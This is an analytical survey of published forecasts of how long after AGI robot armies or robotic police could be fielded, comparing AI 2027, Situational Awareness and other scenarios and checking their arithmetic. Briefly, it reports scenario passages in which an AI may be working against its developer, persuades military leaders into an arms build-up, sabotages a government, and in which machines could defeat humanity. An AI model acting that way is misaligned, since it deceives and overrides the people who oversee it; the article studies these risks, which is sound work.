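# Published estimates of the lag between AGI and robot armies or robotic police

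## What the lag measures

The lag between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and robot armies or robotic police is the time a state would need to replace its soldiers and police officers with machines once AI can do the mental work that people do. Forecasters, economists and AI risk researchers have published estimates ranging from about a year to several decades. Much of the spread comes from their disagreements about factories, parts and technology, but some arises only because they are timing different things.

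People ask about the lag because no ruler can use force without other people's help. A government that wants to clear a square needs soldiers or police to do it, and they can refuse. In October 2025 an elite army unit in Madagascar, CAPSAT, joined protests against President Andry Rajoelina and told other units to refuse to shoot, as the German broadcaster DW reported in *Madagascar* (2025). Rajoelina fled, and the army then took power itself, as Taha (2025) reported in *Madagascar protests*. Even dictators depend on others in this way, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) from Forethought, which researches the arrival of advanced AI. Robot soldiers loyal to one person would end this dependence. Anthropic has the same worry, and wants its AI model Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help with them. Binder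 (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, describes a slower loss: governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that need has kept governments answerable.

### Where the clock starts

AGI means AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. A system that did an accountant's work for ten times an accountant's salary would not qualify. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses much the same definition, and imagines giving the system a task as one would a skilled employee and expecting it to be done competently. Small changes in the wording of the definition can make a large difference to forecasts. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

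Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines it as AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In the scenario, a "superhuman coder" appears in March 2027. It matches the best human at the coding involved in AI research, but works faster and is cheap enough to run in many copies. An AI with the same advantage in all the cognitive tasks of AI research follows in August, and superintelligence in December. By the end of 2028, in the darker of the scenario's two endings, factories are producing a million robots a month. The lag to that figure is about a year if counted from superintelligence and 21 months if counted from the superhuman coder.

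The time between automated coding and superintelligence is itself a guess. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of the full automation of coding, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three years. The remaining 40% covers a longer gap or no superintelligence at all. A lag counted from automated coding could therefore exceed one counted from superintelligence by a few months or by many years. The project has also revised its dates since. Its December 2025 model put the superhuman coder at 2032, while its earlier model put it at 2027 or 2028. A later arrival of AI would not in itself lengthen the lag, and might shorten it, because the robot industry keeps growing in the meantime.

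Other estimates measure the lag from the arrival of a physical capability. Forethought considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and assumes that this AI can also do physical work, including controlling robots that fully replace soldiers. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Denain and Rivière of Epoch AI suppose that humanoids or other mobile machines become able to do most manual tasks, and that a demand shock follows, a sudden and very large rise in demand that pushes producers to expand as fast as they can. They look at output three years after the shock. Anyone who adds those three years to a forecast date for AGI is assuming that robots become capable on the day AGI arrives.

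### Where it stops

The lag to a robot army is best measured to the date when a force is fielded, with armed robots in service, maintenance crews (human or robotic) and a working chain of command. A production rate of a million robots a month does not show that such a force exists. In *AI 2027*, some of the new manufacturing capacity goes to consumer goods and some to weapons, but most goes to building more manufacturing capacity. The United States and China are "bristling with new weapons" in 2029, after robot production has scaled up.

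The lag needs careful definition because weapons that pick their own targets already exist. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) defines an autonomous weapons system as one that selects and engages targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs. Missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun have had some degree of this autonomy for years, and both countries still need soldiers. The political effect depends on how many people still have to cooperate. A remote pilot can refuse to fly a drone, and even a drone without a pilot needs people to load it, repair it and guard its base until machines do those jobs as well.

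Not everyone treats the complete replacement of soldiers as the threshold. Forethought argues that military AI could pose a significant risk of a coup well before the whole military is automated, since small forces have sometimes been enough when others didn't intervene. A police force that needs no people is a different end point from an army that needs none, if only because police spend so much of their time dealing with individuals at close quarters. Human Rights Watch expects autonomous weapons to reach law enforcement, and argues that the mere threat of their use could frighten people out of protesting. If so, the machines would have some of their political effect before they could do most police work.

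### Four stages between the two

However the lag's start and end are defined, a state that wants robot enforcers must develop capable robots, wait for factories, expand output, and deploy the machines.

Binder thinks AGI would supply most of the missing capability. A system that could do every job people do remotely would need real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and the ability to keep learning, and those skills would also let it run a machine. Machines have long been able to do skilled physical work under competent control, but they lacked a cheap controller. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery at a distance. This is a decent argument that hardware is no absolute barrier, but a manipulator in a radiation laboratory falls far short of a robot that can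 keep up with infantry in the rain. Forethought, which also expects robots to become cheap, grants that matching humans at all tasks still needs significant technological progress. Depending on who is right, this stage takes almost no time after AGI or takes up most of the lag.

Factory latency is the wait between deciding to expand and the first output of new or refitted plants. Denain and Rivière estimate that, with massive demand and no shortage of money, it would be six to nine months in China and two years or more for a new plant in most Western countries. Until those plants start producing, output cannot rise much above its existing trend.

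Output then grows as more plants open and parts makers expand to supply them. The published estimates rest on quite different assumptions about who does this work. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run everything, and they mostly set aside robots that help to build robots. Binder focuses on such robots and expects an industrial explosion, in which physical growth accelerates once machines can build more machines without human labour. In *AI 2027* a superintelligence directs the construction and instructs human workers in every detail.

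Production estimates leave out fielding, the stage in which an army arms the machines, tests them, learns to maintain them and decides who may give them orders. Forethought expects militaries to be cautious about all this by default, but also expects competition with rival states to push them to hurry. Parts lists and growth rates can't establish whether caution or competition would have more influence.

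The four stages can overlap, so adding up separate estimates for each can overstate the lag. Manufacturers can start building plants before the robots are good enough if they are confident that the robots soon will be, and an army can test early models while factories are still making a few hundred. The lag is shorter when investors and generals act before the previous stage is finished.

### Rate, stock and doubling time

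The production rate is the number of robots made per year, and the stock is the number of working robots. Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double, so it means little unless the quantity is specified. Suppose a country makes 10,000 robots in its first year, doubles its output every year, and loses none to wear. In the second year its production rate doubles to 20,000, while its stock triples from 10,000 to 30,000.

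| Year | Robots made during the year | Working robots at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 150,000 |
| 5 | 160,000 | 310,000 |

A government that wants 300,000 working robots has them by the end of year five, but a forecaster who defines the end point as output of 300,000 a year has to wait until year six. If each robot lasts only three years, the stock at the end of year five is 280,000, so the government also has to wait. If robots never wear out and output levels off at 160,000 a year after year five, the stock still doubles in just under two years.

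Monthly production figures can also be mistaken for the number of robots that exist. A million robots a month is 12 million a year if the pace holds, but far fewer than 12 million may exist when factories first reach that pace.

The published doubling times measure different quantities too. Denain and Rivière give the doubling time of yearly production, separately for each type of robot. Binder gives the doubling time of the physical output of a whole automated economy, which includes steel, electricity and machine tools as well as robots. Binder counts goods rather than money, arguing that prices would lose their usual meaning once machines made nearly everything. *AI 2027* also gives the doubling time of an economy, that of the special zones where the new factories stand. The figures for robot production and for whole economies are not interchangeable. In Binder's model of the build-out,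 robot production climbs from near zero into the millions while electricity generation, already a huge industry, only doubles or quadruples.

### What counts as a robot

Denain and Rivière sort robots into five types. Today's humanoids can do little useful work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing. Quadrupeds, or four-legged robots, are in demand for inspection, security and surveillance. Robotic arms work mainly in electronics and car factories. Most wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. The fifth type is drones, and the war in Ukraine has driven a surge in military ones.

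The choice among these types can matter more than any growth rate. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and about 16 million drones, a thousand times as many. An army of drones would therefore draw on an industry that already exists at scale, while humanoid infantry would start from almost nothing. But one type cannot always replace another. A drone can watch a crowd or strike a target, but it cannot make an arrest.

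Robots that build also differ from robots that fight. Binder expects the workforce of an automated economy to consist overwhelmingly of industrial machines, such as factory arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases, few of which need to look like a person. An estimate that counts these robots mostly counts workers, not soldiers or police. The workers could make weapons or armed robots, but estimating the number of armed robots from the number of workers requires a further assumption about what their owners choose to build.

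### How people have arrived at their dates

Narrative scenarios such as *AI 2027* describe events month by month, which forces the writers to commit to dates, though each date is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. Analysts of AI-enabled coups consider how far militaries would have to automate before such a coup became a real danger. Growth calculations like Binder's use government accounts of what each industry buys from the others to work out how fast an economy could expand if machines supplied the labour. Industrial history provides measurements of how fast factories responded to past demand shocks, above all the Second World War, when car factories switched to military vehicles, but people disagree about how closely a robot boom would resemble a war. Supply-chain data put upper limits on robot production. Denain and Rivière compare the parts a robot needs with the number the world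 now makes, focusing on precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints that trade motor speed for force. Expert surveys and forecasters' stated probabilities can account for delays that nobody has data on, such as an army's reluctance to trust the machines.

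## The AI 2027 scenario: a million robots a month within a year of superintelligence

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now directs the AI Futures Project, wrote *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, each time asking what would most plausibly come next. The robots come late in this chain of guesses, and *AI 2027* warns that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. The story splits in October 2027, when a committee decides whether OpenBrain, a fictional American company, should keep using an AI it built that may be working against it. In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain goes back to a safer model and rebuilds from there.

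### The dates in the race ending

A reader who wants a lag from the race ending can start the clock at any of six events.

| Event in the race ending | Date | Months until a million robots a month |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 21 |
| OpenBrain announces AGI | July 2027 | 17 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 16 |
| AI vastly better than the best human AI researcher | November 2027 | 13 |
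| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 12 |
| Military and industrial build-up | mid-2028 | about 6 |

July 2027 is the best starting point for measuring the lag from AGI. In that month of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain releases a model that costs a tenth as much as its best one and still outperforms the company's typical employee. Measured from then, the lag is 17 months.

Most of the physical growth happens in the last six of those months. During the first half of 2028, the superintelligence spreads through government and office work. It then convinces the American military that China is using AI to build new drones, robots and missiles, while China's AI makes the same case in Beijing. The generals set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop, and both countries start building. Factory latency alone would use up all the remaining time, even at the six to nine months Denain and Rivière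 expect in China.

In the race ending, the United States and China have swarms of tiny armed drones and new missile interceptors in 2029, and they agree to stop the build-up. By the end of that year, about two years after superintelligence, everyone in the story knows that the machines would win a fight against humanity. This is the closest the race ending comes to giving a date for a deployed force that could work without human enforcers. AI 2027 doesn't give the number of armed robots such a force would need.

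### How output reaches a million a month

Each country sets up special economic zones, where an AI acts as central planner and the government waives the usual red tape. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. High pay attracts people who lost jobs elsewhere, and the AI instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Many of the factories come from the car industry.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* gives the arithmetic behind a million robots a month. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so a company that bought and converted a tenth of the car plants might make 100,000 robots a month, at one robot for each car. Converting every car plant would raise that to a million, but the country would then make no new cars. Making machines much smaller than cars would also increase output, as would new plants that the early robots help to build. *AI 2027* expects many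 kinds of machine and a great deal of construction, but doesn't say how much each contributes.

*AI 2027* guesses in a footnote that industrial conversion run by a million superintelligences would go about five times as fast as it did in the Second World War, but describes the estimate as very uncertain. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander uses the Willow Run bomber plant as the wartime benchmark. Ford took three years to get from the government's request to producing a bomber an hour. At five times that pace, it would take just over seven months, which is close to the time between the start of the build-up and the end of 2028.

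AI 2027 also gives a doubling time for the economy of the zones, which would be about a year if they were truly autonomous and is shorter because they can trade with everyone else. That growth is too slow to explain the robot figure. If robot output grew only as fast as an economy that doubles every year, going from 100,000 a month to a million would take 3.3 doublings, or more than three years. Elsewhere, AI 2027 describes economic growth speeding up by about one and a half orders of magnitude, which would cut today's 20-year doubling time to seven or eight months. Even at that pace, the tenfold rise would take two years.

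Reaching a million robots a month depends mainly on taking over existing car plants, parts makers, steel and workers. The authors seem to agree, since they expect trade to matter most while the robot economy is young and there is "lots of stuff in the human economy to cannibalize". Robots that build robots matter more after 2028.

### A factory's weight in cars

AI 2027 argues that a robot economy could double in under a year by comparing the weight of a factory with the weight of what it makes. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes 750,000 vehicles a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. AI 2027 has no figure for the plant's own weight, so it estimates one from the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At the same weight per square foot, the plant's 4.5 million square feet would weigh about 590,000 tons, and probably less, because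 a skyscraper needs heavier supports. AI 2027 puts the plant's weight at "well less than a million tons".

The plant would produce its own weight in cars in under five months if it weighs 590,000 tons, the scaled figure, or in eight months if it weighs a million tons.

The Shanghai plant assembles cars but does not make all the parts. Mines, steel mills, battery works, glassmakers and chip factories do much of the work first, and the calculation leaves out the weight of their buildings and machines. A workshop that only fitted wing mirrors to finished cars could not reproduce itself or anything else, yet it would do even better on this test, because a two-ton car would leave it every few minutes.

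A fair comparison would include the weight of everything needed to make the cars from ore, counting only the share of each supplier that serves the plant. With the figures in AI 2027, the plant and its suppliers could together weigh 1.5 million tons and still produce their own weight within a year. The suppliers' share could then be about 900,000 tons, or one and a half times the weight of the plant. AI 2027 does not estimate the actual weight of that share. If it were ten times the weight of the plant, the system would need more than four years to produce its own weight.

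Weight is a crude measure because much of a factory is concrete and plain steel, which are easier to make than cars, but it also holds presses and machine tools, which are harder. A commenter on *thoughts on ai 2027*, a review on the forum LessWrong, proposed a stricter test. A group of 500 robots working in repair shops, machine shops and assembly plants would be a viable system if they could make more than 500 new robots, along with the factory and the machines, before their own bodies wore out. The Shanghai calculation does not measure how close current industry is to passing this test.

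This objection weakens the estimated doubling time more than the 2028 date. AI 2027 assumes that the zones will need their own raw materials and energy only once the robot economy is as large as the human one. Until then, an assembly plant with outside suppliers is enough, provided the suppliers can make robot parts.

### Robots and weapons in the slowdown ending

In this ending, safety work delays OpenBrain, and superintelligence arrives in April 2028 instead of December 2027, but the robots still come sooner. Both governments announce their special zones in February, when OpenBrain's best AI already beats top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Production is projected to reach a million robots a month by the middle of the year, about two months after superintelligence and 15 months after the superhuman coder.

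AI 2027 has a lag of twelve months in its race ending and two in its slowdown ending because building starts at different times. The zones open about six months after superintelligence in the race ending and are under way before it in the slowdown ending. In both endings, output takes only four to six months to reach a million robots a month. The figure of "a year from superintelligence" therefore depends as much on a political assumption about when governments act as on an industrial one.

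AI 2027 concedes that this pace would be faster than any past conversion of assembly lines. In support, it cites Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the normal time. AI 2027 takes the remark "with a massive grain of salt" and says it would otherwise have projected much faster growth.

The robots of May 2028 match or exceed human dexterity for most types of movement. They can walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. There are too few of them to take everyone's job, and the Pentagon gets first priority. Most work in factories and on construction sites. *AI 2027* explains in a footnote that many can't move around and are new kinds of machine tool. The monthly total includes these and self-driving vehicles.

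Many other robots are weapons, chiefly drones and missiles. AI 2027 describes the robot army as "much smaller than human armies" but with far more advanced technology. According to a footnote, the new robots are smarter than people only while large AIs in data centres control them over the internet. If they lose the connection, they fall back on small onboard AIs that can manage most simple jobs. Jamming the signal would therefore make the force much less capable.

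A treaty in July slows the arms build-up, though the number of robots and factories keeps growing. In 2029 the American government has a superintelligent surveillance system that mostly limits itself to real crime. Around 2030 the Chinese government tries to suppress pro-democracy protests, and its own AI systems sabotage the attempt. In this scenario, China seems to have come to rely on AI to control its people within about two years of superintelligence, but neither ending describes robot police.

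### Where "five times faster" comes from

Kokotajlo explained the figure most fully in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He starts from how fast people have rebuilt an economy when they had the political will, then estimates how much faster a superintelligence could do it. He supposes that Elon Musk might be twice as fast as other leading industrialists, and takes the wide spread in ability among industrialists as a sign that people are nowhere near a natural limit. He infers that a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk, and so at least four times as fast as the other leading industrialists. His team guessed "maybe five".

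Alexander gave a lower figure when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him and Kokotajlo for *2027 Intelligence Explosion* on the day the scenario came out. He said that if everything went right, conversion might go three times faster than it did for the bombers, taking about a year. Neither the threefold nor the fivefold speed-up was measured. The threefold one fits the twelve months after superintelligence in the race ending, while the fivefold one fits the shorter build-up from mid-2028.

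The comparison with Musk is most convincing for the work that managers control. Alexander called the bomber conversion "a comedy of errors", so a planner that made fewer mistakes would save substantial time. He also argued that Musk speeds up his companies by pestering people about individual parts, but has limited time to do it. A rocket's supply chain has 10,000 parts, and a separate copy of the AI could follow up on each one full time.

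But someone still has to build and ship the machine tools, concrete has to set, and a new gearbox has to run for a long time before engineers know when it will fail. Thinking faster does little to shorten these steps. If they made up a third of a three-year conversion, even perfect management could not bring it below a year.

Two more recent examples from Kokotajlo show that output can rise by orders of magnitude in a few years. Ukraine makes several million drones a year, up from what he guesses was a few hundred a year when the war began. AI companies have roughly tripled their training compute each year, without a war or superintelligence. However, small drones are about the easiest robots to make, and three or four years, the time ordinary people needed for this growth, is still much longer than six months.

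### Objections and replies

Patel doubted the comparison with bombers because humanoid robots are more sophisticated machines. Alexander replied that today's car plants are also more sophisticated than the bomber factories of the 1940s. His reply is reasonable, but the comparison depends on how much the new product differs from the old one, which neither man tried to measure. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that robots and cars probably use similar kinds of components and materials. This is true of motors, wiring and sheet metal, but much less true of the precision reducers in a robot's joints.

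Patel and Kokotajlo disagreed more deeply about how much a superintelligence would have to learn by experiment. Patel pointed out that SpaceX needed two decades of experiments and unexpected failures, even with very capable people, and that China could copy Western technology, whereas a superintelligence would have nobody to copy. Kokotajlo accepted that industry advances through learning by doing, but he expects superintelligences to need fewer experiments because they would learn more from each one than the best human could.

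He then asked Patel when the automated factories could keep running and expanding even if all humans suddenly died, assuming an army of superintelligences existed in early 2028 and the president was eager to use it. Patel said he would need to work through the numbers, but offered "maybe 2040". Kokotajlo summed up their disagreement as ten years versus one.

Patel's date is for a later milestone than a million robots a month. A country could reach that output with millions of people still working in its mines and parts factories, so Patel could be right about 2040 even if robot production reached a million a month years earlier. His views on AI have since changed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that forecast is about AI, not factories.

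Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo how much lobbying, regulation and people's slowness to adopt new tools would slow the robots down, since these already cause companies to miss out on plenty of money. "Enormously", he replied. "That's why it takes a whole year". He argues that wartime planners faced the same obstacles, so the historical record already includes the delay, and that a superintelligence would overcome obstacles faster.

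The estimate of "five times faster than the war" holds only if the 1940s are a fair comparison. The United States was fighting a world war for most of that conversion, whereas in the scenario's mid-2028 it is in an arms race but at peace. Much of the environmental and planning law that now slows American construction came later. AI 2027 relies on special zones to solve the legal problem and on fear of China to create the urgency. If either is missing, the wartime pace is no longer a sound baseline.

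Kokotajlo is also unpersuaded by warnings about scarce minerals. He told Rodriguez that he had looked into several critics had suggested and that none came close to changing the scenario, though he couldn't remember which they were. He would change his mind if shown a specific bottleneck that even a superintelligence could not get around. This is a reasonable standard, but it leaves critics to find the bottleneck, and a dozen moderate shortages could delay a factory as much as one severe shortage.

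The LessWrong review *thoughts on ai 2027* objected to the scenario's emphasis on humanoid robots, arguing that billions of human-shaped workers who can follow instructions already exist, so a superintelligence would have more use for other designs, such as four-legged machines with wheels for feet. One of the scenario's authors replied that he "should have placed less emphasis on the humanoids", but he still expected them to matter because a planner who can mass-produce only a few designs at first should pick the most flexible. His concession makes a million robots a month more plausible but less informative about armies, since a larger share of the robots would be unusable for patrols.

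In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra responds to others' worry that capable AI would have too few robots to control. She says poor AI probably holds humanoids back today, so better AI would make the existing ones useful at once.

Alexander may be the most telling sceptic, since his name is on the scenario. He admits he is "skeptical" of the step from three years to one, but writes that he can object only on vague heuristics, while Kokotajlo and the other forecasters have researched the question. He told Patel he gave about a 20% chance of things moving as fast as they do in the scenario. He said the pace was Kokotajlo's estimate, and that he was defending it as a possibility worth preparing for.

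### The AI dates have moved, and the robot figures have not

When AI 2027 was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. They then moved their forecasts later, and have since reversed most of that change.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace on the measures they could quantify. At that rate, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their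 work. The August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) were slightly earlier still.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself had caused most of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress by much. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously estimated a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

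These updates are about AI, and the dated notes added to *AI 2027* since publication also correct its AI forecasts but leave its figure of a million robots a month unchanged. The table shows when production would reach that rate if the interval after each new AI date were the same as in the race ending. The dates in the last column come from adding that interval to each AI date, and the forecasters have not endorsed them.

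| Forecast | AI milestone | A million robots a month, at the original interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario, April 2025 | Superintelligence in December 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% of the scenario's pace, February 2026 | Superintelligence in mid-2029 | mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo's median, April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| All the forecasters, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | May 2028 to April 2029 |

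There is little reason to expect the interval to stay fixed. METR found faster progress in AI research, which does not make machine tools arrive any sooner. The scenario also assumed that by 2027 several companies, including Tesla, would have built large fleets of robots and the factories to make them, giving the superintelligences training data and a head start on production. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. If AI keeps to the scenario's dates but the robot industry falls behind, the lag will be longer than in the scenario.

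## Situational Awareness and other scenarios with dates

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) appeared ten months before *AI 2027* and tells a similar story, but gives far fewer dates for the robots. Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. The book-length essay argues that AGI could arrive by 2027 and that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis, so he had a financial interest in persuading people.

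Two slower scenarios followed in 2025. *Android Dreams* is by a former employee of the start-up Dyna Robotics and of Tesla's humanoid robot programme, Optimus. *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* is by a blogger who writes as L Rudolf L. Both describe robots in much more detail than Aschenbrenner's essay does, and Rudolf gives a date for a robot army.

### What Aschenbrenner dates and what he only asserts

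Aschenbrenner uses "AGI" to mean roughly a remote worker that is as intelligent as the smartest people and can do an AI researcher's whole job. In his fast scenario, AGI in 2027 leads to superintelligence in 2028. In a slower scenario, automated engineers with blind spots appear in 2026 or 2027, systems that can do over 90% of AI research appear a year later, and superintelligence comes in 2028 or 2029.

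He is much vaguer about what comes next. In his chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, superintelligences "soon" solve robotics, and an industrial explosion follows. Factories are run first by human managers, then by AI directing human workers, and finally by swarms of robots, but he doesn't say how long each step takes. One of his tables lists how long the world economy took to double in each era, from 230,000 years under hunting to 15 years under industry. The row for superintelligence gives a tentative start date of 2030 and "???" for the doubling time.

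The economic growth rates in Situational Awareness span too wide a range to work out a number of robots from them. The essay suggests 30% a year or more, and "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". An economy growing at 30% a year takes about 2.6 years to double, while one that doubled twice a year would grow nearly 40-fold in that time.

Aschenbrenner comes closest to estimating the lag in an aside in *Situational Awareness*. He says robots might cause "a few years of delay" while AI researchers solve the remaining problems, engineers test machines in the physical world, and factories make the first robots without robot labour. He doesn't expect a longer delay. If "a few" means two to five years after superintelligence in 2028 or 2029, robots would stop holding back the economy between 2030 and 2034. Fielding a robot army or police force would take longer.

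### His robot factories, drones and police

The military claims are mostly in a chapter on competition with China. Aschenbrenner writes that multiplying robot factories would let the leading country make millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, and thinks older militaries would be "hopelessly outclassed" within years.

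*Situational Awareness* relies mainly on the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones, thanks to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The war is good evidence that such a lead can be decisive, but the coalition's tanks had human crews, so it doesn't help estimate when robots will replace human crews.

Aschenbrenner thinks early superintelligence might give its owner a decisive military advantage through hacking alone, before the AI has many machines to command. His date for that advantage therefore can't be used as the date of a robot army.

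The lag matters politically because, according to Aschenbrenner, a dictator with superintelligence could have an army and millions of robotic police officers, all programmed to obey him perfectly. Coups and popular rebellions would then no longer threaten the regime. Aschenbrenner gives no year or production rate for such a force, and he doesn't discuss how a government would test or maintain it.

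### Is robotics mainly a problem of algorithms?

Aschenbrenner once thought that robots would slow everything else down. He changed his mind because he came to think that robot hardware was nearly solved and that the main remaining problem was machine learning. Language models could learn from the internet, but there is no comparable record of how to move a body, so developers need workarounds, such as starting from a model trained on text and images or letting robots practise in simulation. He expects hundreds of millions of automated researchers to find good workarounds.

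He is probably right that better AI would make existing machines far more useful. Binder's history of remote manipulators supports this, since people have long done skilled work through fairly simple machines. But algorithms alone may not supply the missing skill. According to *Android Dreams*, the largest dataset of robot actions is less than 0.01% of the size of a leading language model's training data, and the real world is too slow for a robot to practise a task billions of times. An automated researcher could invent a method that needs less data, but people or robots would have to collect whatever data it still needed.

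Even with a perfect algorithm, manufacturers would still have to make robots in large numbers. Vision of Humanity, a website on peace and conflict, reports that two Chinese manufacturers, Unitree and AgiBot, each sold more than 5,000 humanoids in 2025. Buyers may be waiting for robots that can do more, so these low sales don't refute Aschenbrenner, but they do show how small the industry would be when the algorithms arrived. Going from the 16,000 humanoids that Denain and Rivière estimate for 2025 to a million a year would take six doublings. To do it in three years, manufacturers would have to double their yearly output every six months.

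The places with the best algorithms may lack the factories for mass production. Chinese plants installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, while American plants installed 32,200. In a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, a writer who has worked at Google and Airbus Defence and Space treats AI software and mass production as two parts of a single military capacity. This seems to describe the problem better than Aschenbrenner does.

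The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the more general objection that getting a machine to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers, and that people wrongly assume supply chains and customer support will take care of themselves. His example is Waymo's driverless taxis, which are still a tiny share of the cars in San Francisco. Human managers ran that expansion, and a superintelligence might run one better. Still, Aschenbrenner fits testing, the first production ramp and the remaining research into the same "few years" without estimating any of them separately.

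### Android Dreams: 100,000 robots by 2030

Most of *Android Dreams* describes the work Aschenbrenner skips over. Its leading American company in the 2020s is the fictional Waytek, which starts by sorting packages in 2026. Operators control robots by hand, Waytek records the movements, and a model learns to imitate them. Once the robots reach 80% of human performance, Waytek sells their labour by the hour.

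Each new kind of job then takes months, because Waytek has to collect fresh data and fit the robots into a customer's operations. The author considers this integration as time-consuming as the AI problem. People also have to stay nearby to help robots that get stuck. By 2030 Waytek has more than 100,000 robots, mostly folding laundry, processing food and sorting packages. Reaching general ability by this route would take over ten years and tens of billions of dollars.

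In the scenario, Waytek earns $10 billion a year at around this point. With 100,000 robots, that is $100,000 per robot, or about $11 for every hour of the year. This is possible only if the robots work nearly around the clock or earn well above $11 an hour.

A rival called Noumena makes faster progress by filming people at work. Two to four cameras at $75 each replace a $40,000 set of remote-control equipment, and the method can handle harder jobs in factories, farms and construction. Noumena still needs footage of each task before its robots can do it, and workers start refusing to be filmed because they know they will lose their jobs.

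In 2029 another company solves long-term memory, which the author calls the last obstacle to human-level "virtual" AI. This is the scenario's closest equivalent to AGI. The next goal is "embodied general intelligence", a robot that performs about as well as an average person at most tasks in an unfamiliar place. In an announcement of the essay, reposted on *Research Notes*, the author predicts this in 2031 and more robots than humans by 2045.

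The lag from AGI to capable robots is therefore only about two years, which fits Aschenbrenner's guess. The lag from AGI to robots outnumbering people is 16 years. Most of the difference comes from manufacturing. The author thinks robots building robots will become self-reinforcing 10 to 15 years from 2025, or 6 to 11 years after the scenario's AGI, because factory design, conventional machinery and raw materials will limit production even after robots can do the labour.

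In the scenario, Chinese companies eventually make humanoids "by the millions per week". Even five million a week from 2031 would produce only about 3.6 billion by 2045, fewer than half the number of people alive today. The prediction about 2045 would require much higher output or a count that includes simpler robots.

*Android Dreams* includes military robots, which appear between 2031 and 2045, but no robot police. Employees at two leading American companies refuse to let their employers sell to the military, but other companies do so instead, and China's largest robot maker is also willing to sell to the military. The American military requires a human observer to approve every violent act. If that rule held, an American government would still depend on human enforcers, though it might need far fewer of them.

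### A History of the Future: robot soldiers by 2034

In Rudolf's scenario, AI that passes for AGI arrives several years before robots matter much. In 2027, OpenAI releases a model that can do a lot of office work without frequent correction, and its chief executive declares that the company has achieved AGI. Around 2030, AI is far better than people at mathematics and coding but only about equal to them at long projects with unclear goals.

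OpenAI sells several hundred thousand household humanoids in 2029 but delivers only about 15,000. By late 2031 it is shipping a million a year, and other companies are selling several million general-purpose robots for factories and other work. In 2033 the world ships 40 million humanoids, which do the work of 80 million people because they work longer hours. The robots shipped in 2035 can do the work of another 1.1 billion people.

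This is slow only compared with *AI 2027*. Manufacturers would have to double their yearly output every eight or nine months to get from the actual 16,000 humanoids of 2025 to 40 million in 2033.

Data is the main limit at first, because robots learn to move by working in varied places, and people have to deploy them there. Later, energy, land, raw materials and regulation matter more. Rudolf assumes that AI makes robot development about twice as fast, while *AI 2027* assumes a fivefold speed-up in converting factories.

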